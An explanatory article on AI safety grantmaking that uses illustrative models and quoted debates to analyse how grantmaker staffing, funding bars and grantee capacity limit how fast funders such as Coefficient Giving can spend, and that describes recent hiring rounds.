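# Grantmaker staffing and grantee absorptive capacity as limits on AI safety spending speed

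## How AI safety grants are made and what could limit their pace

AI safety philanthropy is charitable funding for work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The field's main concern is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Donors fund technical research into keeping AI systems under control, policy work and advocacy, independent testing of new models, and courses and fellowships that bring people into these jobs. Nonprofits, universities, companies and individual researchers receive grants. For example, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, helped start the technical research group Redwood Research and still funds it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

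*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that donations to the field grew from around $9 million in 2017 to over $400 million from Coefficient alone in 2025. Coefficient, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, shared the 2025 figure privately with the guide's author, a former employee.

Donors have often had more money for AI safety than they gave away in a year. Perhaps too few people were choosing grants, or too few organisations could have used more money well. Donors may also have saved money because they expected transformative AI to arrive later. The explanation matters because a new billionaire donor changes little if grantmakers don't have time to decide where the money should go.

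### The main funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs application rounds that distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. A round takes six to eight months, but people trusted by Tallinn or the fund's advisers can approve quicker "speculation grants" in the meantime.

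The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, most of them small and many to individuals and new projects. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they were stepping back. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and now funds much of the same kind of work.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors. It offers grant recommendations to those who give over $1 million a year, as it explains in *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, and also runs its own funds.

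Manifund gives individuals outside its staff a budget and lets them choose the grants, a practice called regranting. It reviews their choices before paying.

### From idea to payment

A grantmaker is a person who finds, investigates and recommends grants on behalf of a funder. In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker judges proposals that applicants send in, often in response to a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes what a funder wants to support. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to run it. Many cases fall in between. For example, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The group had already considered the idea, and 80,000 Hours reports that his advice and a grant were the deciding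 factors.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker usually talks to the potential grantee next and writes a short note, so that senior colleagues can object before anyone has spent weeks on the idea. Some teams skip this step, especially for renewals and proposals from an open call. Certain senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

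In the next stage, the grant investigation, the grantmaker judges the project, its people and its budget before a grant is approved. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the money would buy, what might go wrong, and what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller sum. AI safety grantmakers rely less on formal cost-effectiveness estimates than grantmakers in some other areas of philanthropy, and more on rules of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. They also talk to people who have worked with the applicant.

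If the case still looks good, the grantmaker sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within one or two weeks. Coefficient calls their approval "conditional approval", but more than 99.5% of the grants that receive it are eventually paid. A partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation then does the legal checks and pays the grantee. In 2024, the median wait at this final stage was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad.

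These times add up to roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation for an ordinary grant to an American nonprofit, and four to six months for one to a foreign university. A project can fall through in that time. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, described a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have meant no grant.

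Slow payment is a different problem from low total spending. Seventy-six days of legal checks and paperwork delay a grant but take little of the grantmaker's time, so the grantmaker can do other work in the meantime. Investigation can reduce total spending because it takes hours the grantmaker would have spent on other grants.

Grantmakers also have work to do after they pay a grant. They commonly check in every six months, and a renewal requires another investigation, sometimes a quicker one. A funder that makes many grants this year therefore commits some of its staff's time in later years. Ending a grant can also cost money. Coefficient's farm animal welfare team explains in *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* that it often gives a grantee one more year of funding when it ends a renewable grant.

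### Five possible limits on spending

Donors' assets are the most obvious limit on grants, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Grants in a given year also depend on how much donors are willing to give. Good Ventures, for instance, stopped funding some of the causes that Coefficient worked on.

Grantmakers can run out of time to investigate potential grants while they still have money to give. Good applicants then wait or never hear from a grantmaker.

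Spending also depends on having projects that can use the money. Room for more funding is the amount a particular organisation could use productively beyond what it already expects to receive. Absorptive capacity is a broader term for how much extra money an organisation or field can spend in a period before the value per dollar falls below an acceptable level. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, which just covers its costs, and talented people are already asking to join. More money would help only the second organisation. Sometimes no organisation yet exists to do the work a funder wants to support. Coefficient's staff wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety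 projects* that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

How many projects count as usable depends on the funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar that a funder requires of a grant. Funders choose this bar, and its effects are hard for outsiders to distinguish from those of a staff shortage. In the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a reader challenged him with five organisations that they thought could each absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, would not discuss particular groups, but he gave reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might be trying to depend less on Coefficient, have uses for the money that would do some good but fall below the bar, or be waiting for an investigation that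 nobody at Coefficient had time to do.

The remaining factor that could affect the pace of grantmaking is timelines, meaning beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive. They can change all the other limits, but they don't limit spending directly.

### Why relaxing a limit may change nothing

Suppose a donor is willing to release $100 million this year. Its ten grantmakers can each investigate $6 million of grants, or $60 million between them. Projects that clear the bar could use $90 million. Spending is then the smallest of the three amounts:

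spending = min(A, G × m, P(b))

A is the money the donor will release, G is the number of grantmakers, m is the dollar amount of grants each can investigate in a year, and P(b) is the amount of money that projects above the funding bar b could use. In the table, only one variable changes at a time, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Money released | Investigation capacity | Projects above the bar | Spending |
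|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Donor doubles the budget | 200 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| More founders apply | 100 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Funder lowers the bar | 100 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Funder hires 5 grantmakers | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Funder hires 10 grantmakers | 100 | 120 | 90 | 90 |

At the starting point, investigation time is the binding constraint, meaning that slightly more of it would raise spending without a change in the funding bar. Doubling the budget only leaves more money unspent. Adding founders or lowering the bar lengthens the queue of projects awaiting investigation, and a lower bar may also do harm because weaker projects compete for the same hours. Hiring five grantmakers raises spending by half, but hiring another five adds nothing because the funder has by then run out of projects.

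Real funding is more complicated than this. A grantmaker can raise m by making larger grants to organisations they already know well. A grantmaker who recruits founders uses investigation time to create usable projects, so the two quantities are not really independent. Different factors can also limit spending in different parts of the field in the same year. A funder might have plenty of computer security proposals but nobody able to judge them, while its policy grantmakers are looking for projects to fund.

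### How timelines act through the other limits

Donors who expect transformative AI in thirty years can reasonably keep most of their money invested and learn more before spending it, but those who expect it in three have much less reason to wait, so they will want to spend faster. Their bar for funding also tends to fall, because a grant only has to achieve more than the same money would if saved, and saved money has little time left to be useful. They also have more reason to favour work that produces results within months over ten-year training programmes.

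In the invented example, though, even if the donor released twice as much money and lowered the bar for grants, spending would stay at $60 million until the funder hired someone or found a way to investigate faster.

Shorter AI timelines can make grantmakers' time scarcer. Muehlhauser writes that as Coefficient's AI teams came to expect transformative AI sooner, they put more effort into active grantmaking, because many gaps that worried them had drawn no good applications. Finding a founder and helping to start an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than judging a proposal or renewing a grant. The teams closed a request for proposals to make the shift and set out to hire more grantmakers.

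It is hard to tell from spending records whether hiring more staff leads a funder to give more. If a funder hires staff and gives more in the same year, the new staff may have made the extra giving possible, or alarm about AI timelines may have led the funder to do both.

### Where the idea came from

The worry that a good cause can run out of uses for money predates large-scale AI safety funding. It owes much to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient later grew. GiveWell asks what an additional donation would change, which is separate from whether the charity's programme is good. For example, it argued that the surgery charity Smile Train was short of skilled surgeons, not money.

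GiveWell complained in *Going deeper on "room for more funding"* (2009) that when it asked charities where more money would go, the replies were vague and seemed aimed at pleasing the questioner. In late 2009 it began asking charities what they would do at several different levels of total funding, so that it could later compare the plans with what happened. Even measuring room for more funding uses up investigation time, and these questions took both sides so long that GiveWell asked them only of groups it thought highly promising.

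On 9 March 2019, an anonymous writer posted *EA is vetting-constrained* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, names the writer as Toon Alfrink. Alfrink argued that the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people who could not find work in it, yet he estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations lacked the money to hire them. He suspected that grantmakers both had very high standards and had too few staff to tell which projects met them. His evidence was anecdotal. One start-up had contacted at least four grantmaking organisations. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

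Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects that support the movement itself, had received fewer applications than she expected and could have spent more time on vetting. Her experience is evidence about one small fund, not about AI safety. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought "vetting" was roughly right but too narrow. She wrote that funders had already made some of the easy grants, and that each further one took more effort to check, advise, refocus or find. On her account, a funder could process every application it received and still have too few grantmakers.

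Benjamin Todd's *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), written for 80,000 Hours, estimated the size of the surplus, which he called a "funding overhang". In his example for 2015, which used numbers he described as semi-made-up, $10 billion of committed money could have provided $200 million a year indefinitely at a 2% withdrawal rate. Employing 30% of the movement's 2,500 people at $100,000 each would have cost $75 million a year, leaving an overhang of $125 million. With his rounded figures for 2021, the overhang was $775 million a year. These estimates cover every cause in the movement, and over a third of the money Todd counted in 2021 belonged to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following year. His account of what the movement lacked has held up better than his figures. Todd thought it was short of people to think of large projects, people to run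 them and grantmakers to evaluate them. He added in a note that these bottlenecks matter more when the work is more urgent, since a patient donor can leave the money invested.

Grantmakers disagree about which shortage matters most. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that most of the capital waiting to go into AI safety was held up because very few advisers could find and vet opportunities. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck in spending billions well, and put more weight on the field's ability to notice important things it was overlooking. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that the main shortage is of organisations. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement for grantmakers, and the new fund was seeking donations to help start organisations.

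## How investigation time limits the money that moves

How much money a grantmaker can move in a year depends on how large the grants are and how long each one takes. For a whole funder, the ceiling is

spending ≤ G × H × S ÷ h

G is again the number of grantmakers, H the hours each has for investigation in a year, S the average grant size and h the average hours spent investigating each grant. Dividing H by h gives the number of grants one person can complete in a year, and multiplying that by S gives their total dollar value.

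### What different kinds of grant cost in time

A full-time grantmaker works about 1,800 hours a year, but not all of that time goes to grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on other work, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and training colleagues. At that rate, about 1,200 hours would be left for grants. The table uses illustrative figures throughout to show what one grantmaker could do in those hours by working on only one kind of grant.

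| Kind of work | Hours per grant | Grants per year | Grant size | Money moved per year | Money moved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals of large grantees | 40 | 30 | $3 million | $90 million | $75,000 |
| New grants to small projects | 60 | 20 | $300,000 | $6 million | $5,000 |
| Founder searches for new projects | 400 | 3 | $2 million | $6 million | $5,000 |

In practice, grantmakers mix these kinds of work. Someone who spends 300 hours a year on renewals, 300 on new grants and 600 on founder searches will move about $27 million. Renewals take a quarter of those hours but account for $22.5 million, or five-sixths of the money. How much a grantmaker moves therefore depends more on which grants they handle than on how fast they work.

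A funder has a limited number of large grantees, so renewals can't fill all of its staff's time. If it has 20 large grantees, renewing them all takes 800 hours, or two-thirds of one person's year. Any additional staff have to work on new grants or founder searches, where each person moves $6 million a year. The average grantmaker at such a funder can therefore move far more money than the next hire would add.

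First-year totals also understate what founder searches achieve. Ten grantmakers who worked only on founder searches would start 30 projects and move $60 million. If half of those projects grew until they needed $3 million a year, renewing them would take only 600 hours and move $45 million. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was a side project of some students when Coefficient made its first grant to it, of $250,000, in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

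Grantmakers also spend time on proposals they don't fund. Suppose that for every new grant of $300,000, a grantmaker spends five hours on each of ten unsuccessful proposals. Each grant then takes 110 hours of staff time instead of 60, and the same person moves $3.3 million a year instead of $6 million. An open call can therefore take a lot of staff time even if it produces few grants.

*Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for estimating h at a real fund. The fund made about 250 grants totalling about $10 million in 2022, and Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, estimated its staff time at around one and a half full-time people. That works out at $40,000 per grant, nearly $7 million per full-time grantmaker and, at 1,200 hours a year each, about seven hours per grant. Habryka also guessed that Open Philanthropy's community-building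 team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight staff, which would mean 19 to 27 hours per grant. That guess is shaky, because he had first given much lower numbers and his colleague Linchuan Zhang counted only five or six people on the team.

The Long-Term Future Fund did not respond quickly, even though it spent only seven hours on each grant. Its median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, and its average over its whole history was 54 days, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal, then its chair. She blamed a structure in which most evaluators also had another job. By September 2023 the fund was also short of money and was holding back applications that would have met its earlier bar. Hiring more evaluators would have shortened the wait but would not have provided the money for those grants.

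Funders also need staff other than investigators. At Coefficient Giving, a separate grants team handles the paperwork after conditional approval. *Money taste dealflow hustle trust*, a 2026 post, lists operations staff and good judges of projects as separate ingredients of a grant programme. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* added that legal risk and operating costs rise with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size, and that grants to individuals or overseas recipients take extra work. If so, small grants are expensive even when the investigation is quick.

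Grantmakers can hand some of the work to other people. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser advertised for recruiters to help his grantmakers find founders. If a recruiter handled 250 of the 400 hours in a founder search, the grantmaker in the table could complete eight searches a year instead of three.

### How much money one grantmaker moves

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called it a low-confidence estimate that had taken him 20 minutes. His estimate rose to perhaps 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles.

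He expected these people to direct over $1 billion in 2026, or between $17 million and $33 million each on his narrower count. The 2025 figure was lower, at $7 million to $13 million per person, if we divide Coefficient's $400 million by the same headcount and leave out other funders. One of Hazell's readers also arrived at about $10 million per person.

In a spring 2026 hiring post, Coefficient Giving said that each grantmaker on its global catastrophic risk teams was responsible, on average, for more than $10 million a year, and that many moved far more, some over $50 million in their first year. Muehlhauser, whose advertisement covered only the AI teams, told applicants that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million.

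These figures aren't directly comparable, because Coefficient's average includes biosecurity staff and seems to describe grants already made, while Muehlhauser was forecasting a new hire's grantmaking in a year of rapid growth. For 2026, the hiring post gives a forecast of around $1 billion for AI and biological risks together, while Muehlhauser expected about that much for AI from Good Ventures alone. Spending $1 billion would take 100 grantmakers at $10 million each, 33 at $30 million each, or ten at $100 million each. Hazell could count at most 60 people doing this work for AI safety at all funders combined, so Coefficient's average probably has to rise well above $10 million for it to spend what it plans.

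The amount of money granted per staff member was probably already rising. Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26% to 36% a year. Coefficient increased its total giving across all causes by over 50% in 2025. Unless that year was unusual for the catastrophic risk teams, their grants were getting larger or they were spending fewer hours on each.

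A few very large grants can also explain much of the difference in how much individual grantmakers move. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Whoever investigated that grant passed Muehlhauser's lower figure with it alone. If the average were $15 million and a fifth of the grantmakers moved $50 million each, the rest would average about $6 million. A multi-year grant can inflate a total further, because a funder that tallies commitments counts the full amount in the year of approval.

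A grantmaker can also move more money than they add to total spending. Suppose a new hire takes over a $36 million renewal from a colleague. The new hire has moved $36 million, but total spending rises only by the grants the colleague makes in the freed time. At the illustrative rates, 40 freed hours produce $200,000 of new grants. Muehlhauser makes the stronger claim that with one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have moved usually stay in an account for another year. He would be right if large renewals and expansions were also delayed by a lack of staff to review them. If senior staff would have handled those grants anyway, the new hire adds much less than the amount they move.

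Hazell also expects funders to give more money if skilled people are available to find and check opportunities, though he gives no example of a donor who has done so. If he is right, hiring a grantmaker would raise the budget as well as the capacity to spend it.

### What goes unfunded

Hazell gives the most direct account of grants lost to lack of time. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected or left in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also describes a steady supply of promising project ideas that his team never seriously explored. Rejected applicants may have been unable to tell whether they were turned down for lack of time or on merit.

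Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance to make room for active grantmaking. The call had invited short expressions of interest in six areas, including law, international governance and technical tools for enforcing rules. Coefficient had meant to keep it open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause if it lacked the staff to evaluate submissions. It aimed to answer each expression of interest within three weeks. Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether an investigation would begin. A single application could therefore require staff time at three stages.

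The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient still expected its giving on AI governance to grow that year, and said it would probably open more calls later.

The closure shows that staff time was scarce enough to force a choice, but not that total spending fell. In the illustrative table, a grantmaker moves $5,000 per hour whether working on new proposals or searching for founders. Applicants with good ideas that nobody at Coefficient had thought of lose out. Coefficient also made the choice because it thought its staff could do more good by starting projects than by reading the applications that arrived. Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have enough people to do both.

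Most of this testimony comes from funders who were recruiting. Muehlhauser's post and Coefficient's were both job advertisements. Hazell had just left Coefficient for another funder, Astralis Foundation, and was encouraging readers to apply for such jobs. They had reason to describe the work as urgent and each hire as valuable. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July 2026, pointed out that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity, and asked what a funder that didn't need more would look like. Hazell doesn't say how many good proposals he saw rejected. A count of proposals that a team had judged above its bar and then dropped would be much better evidence.

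Still, the complaint predates the 2026 hiring campaign. In September 2023, Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that many grantmakers there were extremely short of time. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder, yet only one person was then working full-time on its technical AI safety grants, which is hard to dismiss as a recruiting pitch. It also had no open applications for that work. Bergal was explaining why a good project might lack Open Philanthropy's money, in a discussion meant partly to raise donations for a different fund.

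### Five organisations that could use $10 million

The blogger Scott Alexander challenged Muehlhauser on 17 May 2026, writing that the extra money would do good even by Coefficient's own standards. He listed five organisations: METR, Apollo and Palisade, which test or study AI systems; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He had not thought the list through and offered it only to show that such organisations were easy to find. If they were that easy to find, he could not see why a shortage of grantmakers should leave money sitting in an account.

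He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had sometimes hired him as a temporary recommender. Its recommenders investigate applicants for a month or two, then move millions of dollars for fairly simple reasons, such as an organisation seeming good and underfunded. He argued that if this method works, Coefficient could copy it, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it.

The four reasons that Muehlhauser gave in reply the next day point to different remedies.

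| Why the gap persists | What it concerns | Would another Coefficient grantmaker help? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other funders' money is scarcer | Donor diversity | No |
| More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient requires | Funding bar | No |
| The organisation has recently found new uses for money, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months | Staffing | Yes |
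| The organisation is in the queue for a renewal or expansion | Staffing | Yes |

Muehlhauser added that Alexander's information might be out of date, if a large grant had just gone through. Another reader, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind.

Staffing is the weakest explanation for a funding gap at organisations like these. If an extra $10 million for a familiar grantee takes 40 hours to investigate, each hour moves $250,000, which is 50 times the figure for a new grant in the illustrative table. Investigating all five expansions would take 200 hours, a sixth of one person's year. A team that believed all five were above its bar, and had no other use for $50 million, would have good reason to investigate them first. Judging whether to double an organisation's size might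 take much longer than judging an ordinary renewal, but even at 400 hours per expansion, each hour would move five times as much as an hour spent on new grants. The funding bar and the funder's wish for other donors are therefore likelier explanations of a lasting gap at large, well-known grantees. Lack of staff is more plausible for small applicants whom nobody at the funder knows.

Alexander's choice between easy and hard grantmaking also omits a middle case, in which a month of part-time work may be enough to judge a known organisation but far too little to find a founder for a project that doesn't exist. Muehlhauser said that many recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round were organisations Coefficient was already happy to support generously. He had specific information that made him doubt some others, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time would have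 chosen them. A reader known as Larks suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to which applicant. That would help the fund's recommenders distinguish organisations Coefficient had judged below its bar from those it had not had time to examine.

In his reply, Muehlhauser expected probably most of the new staff time, at least on his team, to go into strategy and active grantmaking, which would also make his own figures harder to reach. A grantmaker who completed three founder searches a year would have to start each project with $10 million to move $30 million, or with over $33 million to move $100 million. Under its governance call, Coefficient Giving usually started new grantees with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. New hires could still reach his figures if they also handled large renewals, or if Coefficient started organisations on a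 much larger scale than before.

### Could the same staff investigate more?

Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, doubted that the field had too few grantmakers. He started from about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. With around ten people in an average organisation, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations, and he expected a capable person to manage many more.

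A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the comparison should instead use the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, because much of a grantmaker's job is bringing new people in. The grantmaker added that renewals could also involve real work. For example, one colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security, which works to protect AI systems from attack, on a shortlist of the most pressing security problems.

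Abramovitch's numbers rule out renewals as the source of the shortage. Renewing grants to three organisations at 40 hours each takes 120 hours, a tenth of the illustrative year. Even if each took three times as long, most of the year would remain. If grantmakers have no time left, they must be spending the rest on proposals that come to nothing, advice to grantees, and attempts to create projects. Jake Mendel, on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, spends most of his time trying to draw in better proposals, according to a passage that Hazell quotes.

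Abramovitch answered that a surplus of money might be a reason for grantmakers to leave and do the work themselves. Scher made a similar point about a field with plenty of money and few strong applicants, which he thought was the closest match to the present one. Extra investigators would have little to investigate in such a field, so they would be useful only if they could create good projects. Scher wanted evidence of how often that succeeds before he believed that Coefficient should hire more of them. His doubt is fair, but it applies less to the proposals that Hazell saw stuck in the queue, which already had people ready to carry them out.

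Funders can also move more money by spending less time on each grant. In the formula, halving the hours per grant has the same effect as doubling the number of grantmakers, without any hiring or training. Buhl, a reader who had worked on starting new organisations, suspected that Coefficient was short of staff because its grantmakers took so long to form detailed views of their own, and asked why it didn't relax that standard. Hazell replied in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already less demanding about rigour in investigations than they had been a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, also reports faster decisions and substantially larger giving. Funders can evidently adjust investigation time, at least to some degree, when they want to spend faster.

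### Would written criteria speed decisions?

Some critics think funders waste time because they judge grants too informally. They would have each funder write down its criteria, assign points to each and score every application. Applicants with little chance could see that in advance and not apply. Junior staff or outside reviewers could do much of the scoring, and managers could compare proposals without reconstructing each grantmaker's reasoning. Scores might also expose a preference for familiar people or kinds of work.

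Coefficient Giving published six criteria for its governance call: how the project was supposed to reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, their strategic judgement, and the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Reviewers of the short expressions of interest concentrated on the first three. But Coefficient judged applications as a whole and assigned no points to the criteria, so an applicant could not tell how much a weak track record would count against a good plan. Publishing the criteria did not save enough time to keep the call open, although a scoring system might have saved more.

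How much time clearer criteria would save depends on the kind of grant. For each successful new grant, the grantmaker spends 60 hours on the grant itself and a total of 50 on ten failed proposals. If clearer criteria halved the number of failed proposals, the time per grant would drop from 110 hours to 85, and the money moved would rise by almost 30%, from $3.3 million to $4.2 million a year. Clearer criteria would do little for renewals, where the funder already knows the applicant, or for founder searches, where nobody has applied.

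Defenders of informal judgement reply that the slow part of an investigation is working out whether a plan makes sense and whether these particular people can carry it out. Grantmakers would still have to make those judgements before filling in a scoring form. AI safety projects also differ so much that one scale may not fit them all. A funder can count a research group's papers, but the count is weak evidence of whether any of them made AI safer, and researchers who know that papers earn points may publish more papers with less in each. Supporters of scoring answer that grantmakers could override the score if they explained why. That would limit the damage, but writing the explanations would also take time.

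Formal grant systems in other fields are not obviously faster. One reader of Muehlhauser's post cited space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and need specialists to assess them. He thought such fields had more grantmakers per grantee than AI safety does. He suggested that funders use part-time external reviewers, which he called the standard remedy for a bottleneck. Clear criteria would make this easier, since outsiders need to know what they are judging. He acknowledged that AI specialists who know the subject and are independent of the applicants may be hard to find.

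At present, a grantmaker must judge both whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, proposes separating these judgments. Specialists would identify what the field needs and publish detailed plans, and grantmakers would judge only whether an applicant can carry one out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, does something similar with its Launch Sequence. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project, and then helps find funders and a leader.

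Reviewing a person against a finished plan should take less time than reviewing a new plan and an unknown person together. Writing the plan uses up some of the time saved, but one good plan can serve many applicants, and its author need not be a grantmaker. It is less clear whether capable founders want to carry out other people's plans. In Buhl's experience, founding one organisation yourself usually achieves more than getting others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and most people with the necessary talent are already doing something equally good.

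## Why funders struggle to hire grantmakers

Good grantmakers are hard to hire for much the same reason good founders are hard to find. Kim observes that the people who best understand what the field needs usually already have influential jobs and rarely want to leave them. A funder can offer more pay, but few people have the right mix of skills, and every new hire takes time from staff who are already busy.

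### Skills, authority and competition

Grantmakers need subject knowledge and a good eye for talent to judge plans and people, and they also have to explain each case clearly to whoever approves the money. Mendel (2025) writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that his team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, but that some strong researchers who apply are unsuitable for other reasons.

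Grantmakers also can't easily replace one another. A colleague of Mendel's said that without him the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in alignment theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), because the colleague knew those areas less well. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving wanted a China specialist fluent in Mandarin and an information security expert, among others (*GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, 2026).

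Hazell adds that a busy manager can't quickly check whether a grantmaker has judged an organisation well, whereas a manager can review a researcher's work before it is shared. Funders therefore hire slowly and wait before giving new staff much independence.

Pay is part of the problem, at least for technical roles. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, staff said the funder aimed for the 75th percentile of pay at large foundations and did not try to match technology companies. After a reader pointed out that some nonprofits paid technical safety researchers up to about $400,000, Open Philanthropy accepted the comparison, moderately raised its advertised pay for technical grantmakers and planned a separate pay scale for them. By spring 2026, starting pay across its catastrophic risk teams ranged from $151,800 for the most junior grantmakers to $319,500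 for the most senior.

Higher pay does little to attract people who prefer other work. Mendel thinks most people who could succeed in research don't want to give it up. In a collection of staff accounts (Coefficient Giving, 2026), Darius Meissner recalls speaking to more than 30 people in AI safety and biosecurity before he joined Coefficient as a chief of staff. Many worried about bureaucracy or asked whether he would do more good by working on the problems directly. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders see little of a grantmaker's work and that the experience may have little value outside AI safety.

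Funders compete with their own grantees for staff. One participant in the 2023 session had heard leaders of other organisations complain that their best candidates kept choosing Open Philanthropy. Someone who becomes a grantmaker isn't available to found an organisation or lead a research project, so hiring more grantmakers can leave fewer people to do the work they fund.

### The public hiring rounds

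Open Philanthropy started recruiting late. Muehlhauser had led its AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, but his priorities kept changing and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might soon disappear. By 2022 he had time for almost none of the work he needed to do. He said in the 2023 session that he should have started to expand the team by 2021. All three of the technical team's grantmakers left for other roles in 2021, according to *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023). Ajeya Cotra took up the work in late 2022, but she began hiring only after spending her first months on emergency grants to projects that had lost funding when FTX collapsed.

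After some private recruitment, Open Philanthropy (2023) opened a large public round that September, and several more have followed.

| Round | Roles sought | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Over 20, across five catastrophic risk teams | 9 November, extended to 27 November | 10 to 15 hires expected as of March 2024 |
| November 2025, technical AI safety | 3 or 4 grantmakers | 24 November, later given as 1 December | No published total |
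| November 2025, senior generalists | Up to 4 | 23 November | At least one role apparently filled by April 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 or more, across five teams | 17 May, extended to 24 May | No published total |
| July 2026, US AI policy and public policy | Grantmakers and a chief of staff | 23 July | No published total |

The 2023 round included researchers, assistants and operations staff as well as grantmakers. In late October, the technical team had about 50 applicants and the governance team about 100, though staff expected many more near the deadline. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) gives the only figure for the outcome. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, expected 10 to 15 hires in total, at most three-quarters of the number advertised, but did not say how many would be AI grantmakers. Some shortfall is normal when a funder advertises several versions of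 a similar job, but Muehlhauser says Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned to.

By November 2025, the technical team had grown to six people, only three of whom investigated grants. Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* (2025), a notice for a recruiting event in San Francisco, listed openings at three levels of seniority. Mendel, who had been the only candidate left when he took the job about a year earlier, doubted that the team would find even the three or four people it wanted.

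In its broader spring 2026 round, Coefficient Giving was looking for at least seven kinds of grantmaker, as well as senior generalists to support its team heads. Muehlhauser said the round was given an extra week because of a lack of applications. In August, Meissner wrote that Coefficient still had "nowhere near" enough people. He wrote this on a page meant to attract applicants, but Coefficient was also spending money on the problem, advertising that month for several recruiters, including headhunting specialists.

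### Is the hiring standard too high?

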